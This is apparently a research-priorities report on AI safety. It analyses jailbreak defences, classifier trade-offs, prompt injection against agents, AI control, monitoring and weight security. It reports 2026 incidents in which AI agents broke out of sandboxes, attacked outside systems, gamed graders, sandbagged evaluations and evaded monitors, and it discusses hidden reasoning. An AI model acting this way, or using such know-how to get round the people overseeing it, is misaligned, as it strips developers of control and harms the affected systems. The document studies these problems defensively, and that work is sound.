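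Supporters of racing can answer that slowing down would also slow alignment research, since researchers need powerful models to study and may eventually use them to do much of the work. This is a serious point about the pace of AI development, but it is a weak defence of racing, because developers in a race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it, mainly aim to reach AGI before anyone else and so have little reason to stop and use their better models for safety.

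### Alignment work in the public interest

Some alignment research may itself speed up the race. Guest and colleagues note that training on human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, which could bring in revenue for OpenAI to spend on more capable successors. They advise governments and charitable foundations to favour alignment work that most reduces large-scale risks relative to how much it adds to a model's usefulness. Companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness, because they can easily measure and sell it, whereas much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. So public money for more useful models might only replace private money.

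Their examples of work with a good ratio include:

- preventing systems from seeking more power than a task requires
- making systems honest, so that people can tell when they are dangerous
- detecting when a system starts to behave in a new way
- deliberately creating misaligned models in the laboratory to study how they fail

Reviewers of the paper sometimes disagreed with these examples. For instance, research on honesty may also make a model's everyday answers more accurate, which companies would pay for anyway.

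Research that reduces risk can still do harm if it doesn't reduce the risk enough. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model is worth $10 billion each to its developer and to society, and that a catastrophe would cost the developer $50 billion and society $5 trillion. The developer gains from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 20 percent, but society gains only if it is below 0.2 percent. Research that cut the chance from 30 percent to 5 percent would lead the developer to release a model it would otherwise have withheld, at an expected cost to society of $250 billion. Licensing could prevent this by letting a regulator block the release.

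Alignment work can also create false confidence, because a method that makes today's models behave well may not work on more capable ones. Guest and colleagues still expect alignment research to be very beneficial overall if funders choose projects carefully. They suggest asking how far each project would reduce the risks of accident and misuse, how far it might increase them, and whether anything could offset the increase. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want technical alignment papers to include a short assessment of how bad actors could use the results. They also think many governance measures, such as independent risk assessments and clearer liability for harm, would reduce either misuse or misalignment risk without increasing the other.

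### Safety without fine control

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose a research programme called "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to make takeover less likely without giving anybody fine-grained control over what AI systems do. Candidates suggested by their discussion include building systems that act on learned habits rather than plans, limiting a system's goals in time and scope, and finding a way to use a system's tendency to preserve its goals as a defence against people who want to change them.

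Each of these has a drawback. Planning and open-ended goals are much of what makes an AI agent valuable, so a company would lose revenue by doing without them. A tendency to preserve goals is useful only if the goals are good, since a misaligned system with that tendency would resist its developers' attempts to fix it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recognise this danger and call for research on whether developers can get the benefit without disproportionately raising takeover risk. They also see promise in AI control, meaning safety measures intended to work even if the AI system is trying to defeat them.

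Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's other main candidate is robustness research, which tries to keep a system's behaviour reliable on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs that an attacker has designed to mislead it. Feedback training and representation engineering change what a model tends to do, so a malicious developer can use them to choose a harmful tendency. Robustness research aims only to make existing behaviour more stable, so they see no equally direct route from it to a misuse catastrophe. If it succeeded completely, users could no longer get around a model's restrictions with cleverly written prompts.

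They add that a perfectly robust system would be impossible to redirect, so a mistake in its original goals could become harder to correct. Robustness would also benefit a dictator who trained a model, because opponents would find the model harder to subvert. Robustness is most promising against misuse when the developer has chosen acceptable behaviour and someone else is trying to change it.

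## Adversarial robustness

A system is adversarially robust if it keeps behaving as its developer intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. This is harder to achieve than ordinary reliability because an attacker searches for the rare input that causes a failure and can keep trying. If a safeguard fails on 1 percent of hostile attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

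### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack a model and then train it to withstand the attacks. People or other AI models write prompts meant to draw out forbidden behaviour. The developers collect the prompts that succeed and train the model to refuse them, while also training it on legitimate requests so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The attackers then look for weaknesses in the retrained model, and the cycle repeats. The model may learn to resist only the kinds of attack it was trained on, so a fair test needs attacks from a source not used in training.

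OpenAI used adversarial training on GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it has broadly released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one set of tests in which half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and another in which unfamiliar attackers adapted to the model's replies over several turns. Astra did better than its predecessors on both. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate a new model's improvement. For the fixed prompts in the system card, OpenAI had instructed its attackers to beat past models, so those models were bound to do badly.

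### Separate classifiers

A developer can also use separate AI models to screen the main model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built such a system to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote questions on these topics, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and reworded these examples to produce more, added simulated attacks and harmless conversations, and trained two classifiers on the result.

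The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model produces it, and after each word or part of a word, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the main model stops generating the answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No report contained answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and no participant got fully detailed answers to more than six, even across several reports.

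The classifiers seem to account for most of the reduction in successful attacks. On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16 percent of the time against a model trained only to be helpful and 14 percent of the time against one also trained to be harmless. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2 percent, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5 percent.

A partial defence can still help if a weapon takes many steps to make. Suppose an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer about each of ten steps. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which they call illustrative, to argue that their safeguards could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude. The model assumes that the steps are independent, which would be false if the attacker had a universal jailbreak.

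### Missed attacks, wrongful refusals and computing time

The developer chooses the threshold at which a classifier blocks an exchange. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more innocent users. A larger classifier can make fewer errors of both kinds, but takes more computing time.

The prototype that withstood those thousands of hours of testing was unusable as a product because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then built a version that needed less compute and had a longer list of permitted topics. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. It blocked over 95 percent of unfamiliar attacks in automated tests, compared with 14 percent for the main model alone. But this version covered only chemical weapons, and the human testers never attacked it, so the best evidence of robustness comes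 from a different system than the best evidence of practicality. When the improved method was applied to the prototype's broader list of restricted topics, it refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) largely closed this gap. Its final system checks every exchange with a classifier that uses the main model's internal activity and needs very little compute. If that classifier flags an exchange, a larger one examines the answer together with the question, and the system combines the two scores. A false alarm at the first stage adds a little computing time rather than causing a refusal, so the first stage can be set to flag exchanges on weaker evidence. It flagged about 5.5 percent of traffic in a month-long trial that ended on 1 January 2026.

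The researchers compared four designs. They counted a flaw as high-risk if a single attack got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | High-risk flaws found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, as in 2025 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
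| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system certainly costs less to run, but it is less certain that it is more robust. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours of work. At the 2025 design's flaw rate, the same number of queries would have revealed between three and four flaws on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Paid testers can also miss flaws that others find. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

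A refusal rate of 0.05 percent means the system blocks 500 of every million exchanges. If one in a million is a serious attempt to build a weapon, nearly everyone the system blocks is innocent. Many are probably scientists, since Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions. Training a model to refuse involves the same trade-off between stopping misuse and allowing legitimate use. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. OpenAI claims that Astra improved in both respects, so better research can evidently ease the trade-off.

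### How long experts need

Outsiders need to check developers' tests of their own safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has a red team that attacks models and measures how much expert work it takes to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Getting answers to forbidden biological questions took 10 minutes of expert work on one system, while the other took more than seven hours and required a new method. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer. It has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

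Protection also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team, reports that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies may since have extended their better defences to hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. But automation may make hours of expert labour a poor measure of safety. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

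The differences between companies are larger still. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. It tried 1,000 random combinations of known attack techniques and 500 that experts put together, and counted a combination as universal if it succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of five fields, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

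| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The zeros don't prove that the last two models are secure. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a particular model, which are often the most powerful, and they describe their test as a minimum standard. The failures are more informative, because passing required only defences that other companies had already publicly described and deployed.

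An attacker refused by one company's model can switch to another's, so improving the best-defended model's safeguards may prevent few attacks while an equally useful model remains easy to fool. Poorly defended models will not become robust just by becoming more capable. UK AISI found that a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and it attributes most of the difference to the effort companies put into defence. Requiring some developers to adopt known safeguards might reduce misuse more than further research would.

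### Graders and monitors as targets

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to train and monitor other AI systems. A grader scores a model's answers during training, and a monitor looks for signs of dangerous behaviour. Both are classifiers of a kind, and the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes.

Suppose honest work earns a full score on 30 percent of a set of hard tasks, but a flaw in the grader gives a full score to one odd kind of answer every time. If the model initially produces that answer once in every 10,000 tries, it will produce about 100 of them in a million tries, and each reward makes another more likely. Training can eventually replace most of the honest work with this trick. Because training searches for flaws much as a human attacker would, this can happen even if the model starts with no intention to deceive.

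People also exploit flawed graders. An automated grader determined how much Anthropic paid the testers of its 2025 prototype, and many of the most successful reports exploited the grader rather than the safeguards. Very long answers, for instance, could earn points for length alone. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers target a system's weakest component, which in this case seemed to be the evaluation method.

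A model that learns to fool its grader is misaligned, and its developers can no longer rely on its scores to judge how well it behaves. The Hugging Face attack is an extreme example, which METR interprets as mainly an attempt to learn how a scorer worked. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its own tests of models' hacking abilities.

A monitor has a similar weakness if developers use its alarms in training. If a model loses reward whenever the monitor flags it, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. A more robust monitor leaves fewer ways to misbehave undetected.

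Adversarial training can also strengthen graders and monitors. Researchers search for answers that score highly but that careful human reviewers would reject, then retrain the grader on them. This works only while the reviewers can tell good work from bad. Robust grading removes one source of misalignment, but it does little to prevent deceptive alignment, because even a perfect grader would give high scores to a model that behaves well because it expects to be watched.

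### Hostile text aimed at agents

AI agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, who can plant instructions in them for the agent to follow. This is called prompt injection. If it succeeds, a third party controls the agent, even though its developer and user both mean well. The agent might then send out private data or damage the computers it was supposed to maintain. UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* treats both these attacks and attacks that corrupt a model's training data or weights as separate from misuse by customers. This report still counts them as misuse, although the person directing the system isn't its user.

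Developers defend against prompt injection by training agents to distinguish the instructions of the people they work for from other text they come across. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of planted instructions that its models resisted rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent with Astra, so failures fell about eighteenfold. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would still have about a 19 percent chance of succeeding at least once, down from 98 percent. That may be enough for an attacker who can plant text on thousands of pages.

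This work may also help against misalignment. A misaligned agent could use planted text to recruit other agents, and agents that reliably ignored unauthorised instructions would be harder to recruit. Something close to this happened in the Hugging Face attack, when one agent hesitated to do unauthorised damage and another posted a signal to go ahead. But OpenAI's published scores come from simulated attackers and don't measure how Astra would treat messages from other copies of itself. An agent might regard another agent working on the same task as a legitimate source of instructions.

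### Do the gains transfer?

UK AISI objects to counting misuse safeguards as protection against misalignment because these safeguards "are not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs". It therefore runs a separate programme on AI control.

Anthropic's classifiers detect information about weapons. A misaligned model could quietly sabotage safety research or hide a flaw in software without mentioning a weapon, so the classifiers might miss it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new constitution could adapt their method to misalignment, but they don't test this. That constitution would also be harder to write, because sabotage can look exactly like ordinary work done badly.

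A jailbreaker has to work on the model from outside, through its prompts, whereas a misaligned model would choose every word of its own output and might know a good deal about its monitors. In the 2025 prototype, the classifiers and the model they monitored were both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reusing the same model makes sense against human attackers, but if the original model were misaligned, the classifiers might be misaligned too. Shah and colleagues require safety arguments to hold even when the monitors are misaligned, which rules out relying on such classifiers without further evidence.

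The objection is weaker for safeguards that act on harmful behaviour regardless of who intended it. A classifier that recognises a cyberattack in progress can stop it whether a spy ordered the attack or the agent began it on its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by Astra "whether that’s due to misuse or misalignment". A misaligned model may also have fewer chances than a human jailbreaker to practise evading a safeguard. The jailbreaker can open another account after a failure, while a deployed model caught attempting sabotage may lose its access. Defenders lose this advantage if developers train the model against the monitor they later use to guard it.

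Astra provides some mixed evidence on transfer. The model became more robust to jailbreaks and hostile text, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

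These results don't isolate the effect of robustness training. OpenAI also changed the data and grading it used to train Astra, which could explain the improvement in alignment, and greater capability could explain the evasion. The results do show that a model can become much harder for outsiders to manipulate while also becoming better at evading its monitors.

A direct test would train two models in the same way, except that only one is trained to resist jailbreaks, and compare how often each cheats, sabotages its work or exceeds its instructions. Another would harden a monitor against human attacks and then train a separate model to defeat it. UK AISI warns that the way evaluators select attacks can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable, so the choice of opponent matters in such a test. Without such experiments, the case for transfer rests mainly on the similarity of the problems.

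### A conditional pass

Robustness research works well against misuse as long as the developer keeps control of the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the classifiers and the trained refusals. UK AISI cites estimates that openly available models trail the best private ones by four to eight months. Even perfect safeguards on private models might therefore delay a wrongdoer by less than a year, unless someone finds a way to protect open models. UK AISI still values the delay, because defenders can use it to prepare. A few months could matter greatly if a government used them to build a detection network for new pathogens. Robust graders and monitors inside a company don't have this limitation, because the company can still use them to train and watch its next model after publishing the weights of the current one.

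Suppose, for illustration, that robustness research achieves 70 percent as much against mass death as the best specialised project. To pass the test for research that serves both risks, it must then achieve more than 30 percent as much against extinction as the best project specialised in that risk. Suppose also that its methods would achieve 60 percent as much if they transfer to misaligned models, and nothing if they don't. The chance of transfer must then exceed one-half. The published evidence doesn't support a probability that high for jailbreak defences in general. Preventing misuse that would have killed everyone adds only a little to the score, under the earlier assumption that this applies to one misuse catastrophe in a thousand.

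The chance should be higher for projects that harden graders and monitors, especially if the researchers test these against models trained to defeat them. Such projects may do less to stop a customer from getting help with a weapon, so they would need a higher score for reducing extinction risk to pass. The best candidates are methods that a company could use both to screen customers' requests and to grade or monitor its own models.

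Companies already pay for some of this work because they lose customers if hostile text can hijack their agents, and because wrongful refusals annoy paying users. This incentive may partly explain why jailbreak defences ranked low in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, although they didn't ask respondents for reasons. A charitable funder would probably add more by paying for independent tests and for experiments on transfer, which could show whether companies' spending against misuse also protects against misalignment.

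## Monitoring, containment and the security of model weights

Defences against jailbreaks usually rely on the model's cooperation, whereas AI control research plans for the possibility that the model is working against its developers. To keep such a model from doing serious damage, researchers study ways to limit what it can access, record and review what it does, and preserve the ability to shut it off. Developers have no reliable way to tell whether a model is hostile, but they can take these steps without knowing.

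### Planning for a hostile model

Shah and colleagues describe control as a second line of defence, which limits the harm if training has failed to produce a model that does what its developer wants. They take much of this approach from computer security, where companies plan for the possibility that an employee will turn against them. A bank, for example, can require two clerks to open the vault without accusing anyone of theft, and the rule burdens honest clerks very little.

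Organisations have long experience of keeping data and national secrets from untrustworthy insiders, while alignment researchers have no comparable body of practice. Mark Xu, in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, thinks this experience makes control much more tractable than alignment.

The experience may not carry over completely. UK AISI calls control a new field, with many open questions to answer before its methods can be applied to advanced agents. Researchers test a safety measure by having a team play the misaligned model, using a substitute AI system in a simulated workplace, and seeing how much harm the team can do. The results are only as good as the simulation, so UK AISI wants more realistic workplaces and simulated opponents. It also wants to know how accurately people can judge suspicious behaviour quickly.

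### What the same measures do against people

To catch a customer planning a cyberattack, a company has to restrict what each account can do, keep records, notice suspicious activity and respond quickly. It has to do the same with its own models. Anthropic, for example, has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). This restricts dishonest employees, outsiders with stolen employee passwords, and AI agents that have more access than their work requires.

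Records also help after an incident. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has been searching its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that uncovers a spying operation can likewise search its customers' accounts for similar signs.

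Monitoring can also reveal problems that tests miss. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways the company's existing tests hadn't captured. Because OpenAI had given only limited, monitored access to the model, it could pause that access, write new tests based on what it had seen, strengthen the safeguards and start again. Such evidence is becoming more valuable because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

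### How a model differs from a user

A company loses more by banning its own model than by banning a customer, because it loses the product rather than one customer's fees. Customers also know little about a company's safeguards, whereas a model may have read about them in training or helped write them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon drive most of the company's security work, including defence against other models.

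Thousands of copies of a model can also work at once. The copies have the same weights, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them, whereas a thousand employees are unlikely to turn against their employer on the same day. Shared flaws weaken any safeguard that uses one copy to check another. If three independent reviewers each miss 10 percent of violations, all three will miss only 0.1 percent of them. If the reviewers are copies with the same blind spot, all three could miss as many as 10 percent.

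Unlike someone investigating a human suspect, a developer investigating a model can put it back into the same situation with one detail changed to see whether it behaves differently, and can examine its internal activity. Anthropic is using both methods to investigate its own incidents.

### Keeping hold of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards and retrain it for any purpose. A model that copied its own weights to an outside computer would likewise be beyond the developer's monitoring, access limits and ability to shut it down. In both cases the weights have to leave the developer's systems, so many of the same security measures apply.

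Shah and colleagues recommend reducing the number of people who can access the weights on their own and giving researchers secure interfaces for their ordinary work. Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. OpenAI encrypts checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. These measures would hinder a spy, a bribed engineer, an escaping model, and a model that recruits a human accomplice.

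Securing model weights has limits against both misalignment and misuse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so from OpenAI's machines, without needing to move their weights elsewhere. Against misuse, protecting the weights only delays harm until openly available models have the same capabilities, and it does little to stop wrongdoers who run the company.

The leading companies' security apparently could not stop a determined state. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale devised by RAND. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that companies at this level can withstand conventional cyberattacks but not espionage by the most capable states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the Financial Times relied on two people familiar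 with the matter and that Reuters could not verify its account. But Anthropic didn't claim to be secure against such attackers, and responded that countering them would take more investment and cooperation with government.

Better security costs money, and it slows research by restricting who can work with a model and how. The experts in the 2025 survey of research priorities rated this work as highly important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. Anthropic's experience suggests why. In a security drive that began in April 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams took until early summer to meet the targets that would let them return. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, three months of work by 150 engineers costs $15 million.

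### After the incidents of 2026

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, have attacked outsiders during tests. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, and the models had been told there was none. Five days later UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during another test, in which it had permission to use the internet.

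Anthropic concluded that it had mostly relied on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment, when it needed several. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train a model with rewards. The company told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, which are computing environments sealed off from other systems (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Its new monitor blocks an attempted escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August.

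Anthropic also asked outside testers to check that every task has a solution, because agents faced with an impossible task often look for a way around the rules. To study this, it trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could be made to reward it. In cybersecurity simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. None of the public Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. Containment alone is therefore not enough, because some of the behaviour it has to contain comes from badly designed training. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments.

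After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run. It had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. In August it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to all of Astra's tool use. When it released Astra in September, it also began monitoring customers' sessions for misalignment.

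OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. The system is supposed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then have 30 minutes to either confirm a false alarm or pause the work. That is far quicker than in July, when days passed. But the actions that Hugging Face recovered from the attack averaged nearly 300 an hour, so an hour's delay could still allow considerable damage. Anthropic avoids this delay by blocking actions before they happen, but this interrupts legitimate work whenever the monitor is wrong.

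Despite the August measures, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. Its post *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not yet have completed its safety training, so containment matters more for it than for a released product.

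OpenAI said it had found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The statement does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. In October METR and Redwood Research disclosed that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

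Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. She argued that what matters is whether companies take as long as they need to reach a reasonable standard of safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that nothing guarantees they will, because they also face market pressure.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work. A monitor that reads it may notice a bad plan before the model carries it out, or learn afterwards whether a harmful act was deliberate. METR's investigators could tell that some of the Hugging Face agents knew they were exceeding their instructions because the agents had written this down.

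This method works only if the model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour. Fortune (2026) noted that studies by Anthropic and others have found that it doesn't always. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that OpenAI designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to lie in their reasoning. This takes care, because written reasoning, like any monitor's alarms, becomes less reliable if developers use it in training. Anthropic discovered in the spring that it had accidentally used written reasoning this way in a fraction of its training runs.

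In GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning, as Gizmodo reported. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the danger of Astra evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It still concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

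Some outside experts worry more about what other companies will do. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that if others copy and extend this design, future models may do nearly all their reasoning where no one can read it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

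Losing readable chains of thought would be worse for detecting misalignment than for detecting misuse. A customer who wants help with an attack has to ask for it, so some evidence of intent will be in the prompts. When the intent arises in the model, the chain of thought may be the only place where it appears in words.

### Whether control matters for extinction

UK AISI writes that, on current understanding, control doesn't work reliably beyond some level of AI capability because the task becomes too hard for human auditors. It therefore also funds alignment research. Anthropic has already found that monitoring gets harder as models advance.

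John Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that AI control may do little to prevent extinction if the systems most likely to kill everyone are too capable for it to work on. He distinguishes an early stage, when AI is roughly as capable as people and can greatly speed up research, from a later one, when it is superintelligent. He considers 2 to 20 percent a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but thinks most of the danger comes later.

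In the scenario Wentworth considers most typical, a company asks an early AI how to align a superintelligence and gets "slop", work that looks right at first glance but isn't. The researchers can't test the answer without building the superintelligence, so they trust it and go ahead. Monitoring for sabotage wouldn't catch this failure, because the early AI isn't scheming.

The importance of early control depends on how likely humanity is to survive the later stage. Suppose the early risk is 10 percent and control removes all of it without affecting the later risk.

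| Later risk | Chance of surviving both stages | With perfect early control | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 81% | 90% | 9 |

A pessimist about superintelligence therefore has much less reason to fund control than an optimist does. One commenter on Wentworth's post assumed a 10 percent risk that control could address and a later 99 percent risk from superintelligence, and concluded that control and alignment both deserve billions of dollars. But with those figures, cutting the later risk to 98 percent would raise the chance of survival from 0.9 to 1.8 percent, nine times the gain from perfect control. The example therefore supports Wentworth's argument unless control is far cheaper than cutting the later risk by that one point.

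Buck Shlegeris, one of the main advocates of control, accepts that Wentworth has described its main limitations. He doesn't think they justify giving control less than about a fifth of safety research effort, because preventing early systems from escaping or sabotaging research seems good under many assumptions about what comes next. Another defender hopes people can use control to develop AI systems that are trustworthy and capable enough to replace every human safety researcher, but not superintelligent. Those systems could then work out how to make their successors safe. If this raised the chance of surviving the later stage from 1 to 2 percent, it would double humanity's overall chance of survival.

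Critics replied that companies would use the same systems to build superintelligence sooner, leaving safety research as far behind as before. One answer was that measures against sabotage speed up only the work that AI systems would otherwise have sabotaged. Scheming systems might sabotage safety research more than other research because poor safety work is harder to detect, but other commenters doubted that they would have this preference. Control also doesn't solve the problem of unintentional errors. Shlegeris treats getting good research from models that aren't scheming as a separate problem, and wants people to work on that too.

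Control might also prevent small disasters that would have alarmed people into acting. The events of 2026 partly support this worry, since OpenAI and Anthropic paused work only after their models had attacked real systems. But letting accidents happen for the sake of the warning would be reckless, and good monitoring can produce the same evidence from failed attempts.

Wentworth later wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their central disagreement but had not resolved it. He expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents can knowingly break rules and cooperate in doing so. But if METR is right that the agents were mainly trying to fool a scorer, the attack provides little evidence about whether such systems would plan a takeover.

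Wentworth's argument is about existential risk, so it doesn't reduce the value of control to a funder who counts deaths. An AI system far below superintelligence could help start a pandemic, with or without being told to. A project that reduces the risk of mass death nearly as much as the best specialised work does needs only a small effect on extinction risk to pass the test for research that serves both risks. Control is worth most to a funder with a high R if the systems it makes usable can do a lot of safety research before anyone builds their successors, and if people can tell whether that research is right.

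## Auditing models through interpretability

Auditors search a model for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour, usually before release. Unlike AI control, which limits the damage a hostile model can do, auditing tries to establish whether the model is hostile. Auditors can question the model and watch how it handles tempting tasks, but a model that hides its goals may behave well throughout. Interpretability research gives auditors another kind of evidence by using a neural network's internal activity to work out what it represents. Companies also use some interpretability techniques to catch customers who want help with attacks, so this research might reduce both misalignment and misuse.

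### Probes and sparse features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through many layers of computation. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Nobody chooses what the numbers mean, but they contain the information the model uses to produce the next token.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one kind of information from activations. To build one that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, researchers collect prompts that experts have labelled as attacks or as harmless. They run the model on these prompts and save the activations from a middle layer. In the simplest design, training then finds a weight for each number in an activation so that the weighted sums tend to be high for attacks and low for harmless prompts. If the list of weights is w and the activations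 of a prompt's n tokens are x₁ to xₙ, the prompt's score is

(w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The probe flags any prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. It takes very little extra compute to run because the main model has already produced the activations.

A probe can find only what its labelled examples have taught it to find. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of "features" and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

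x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

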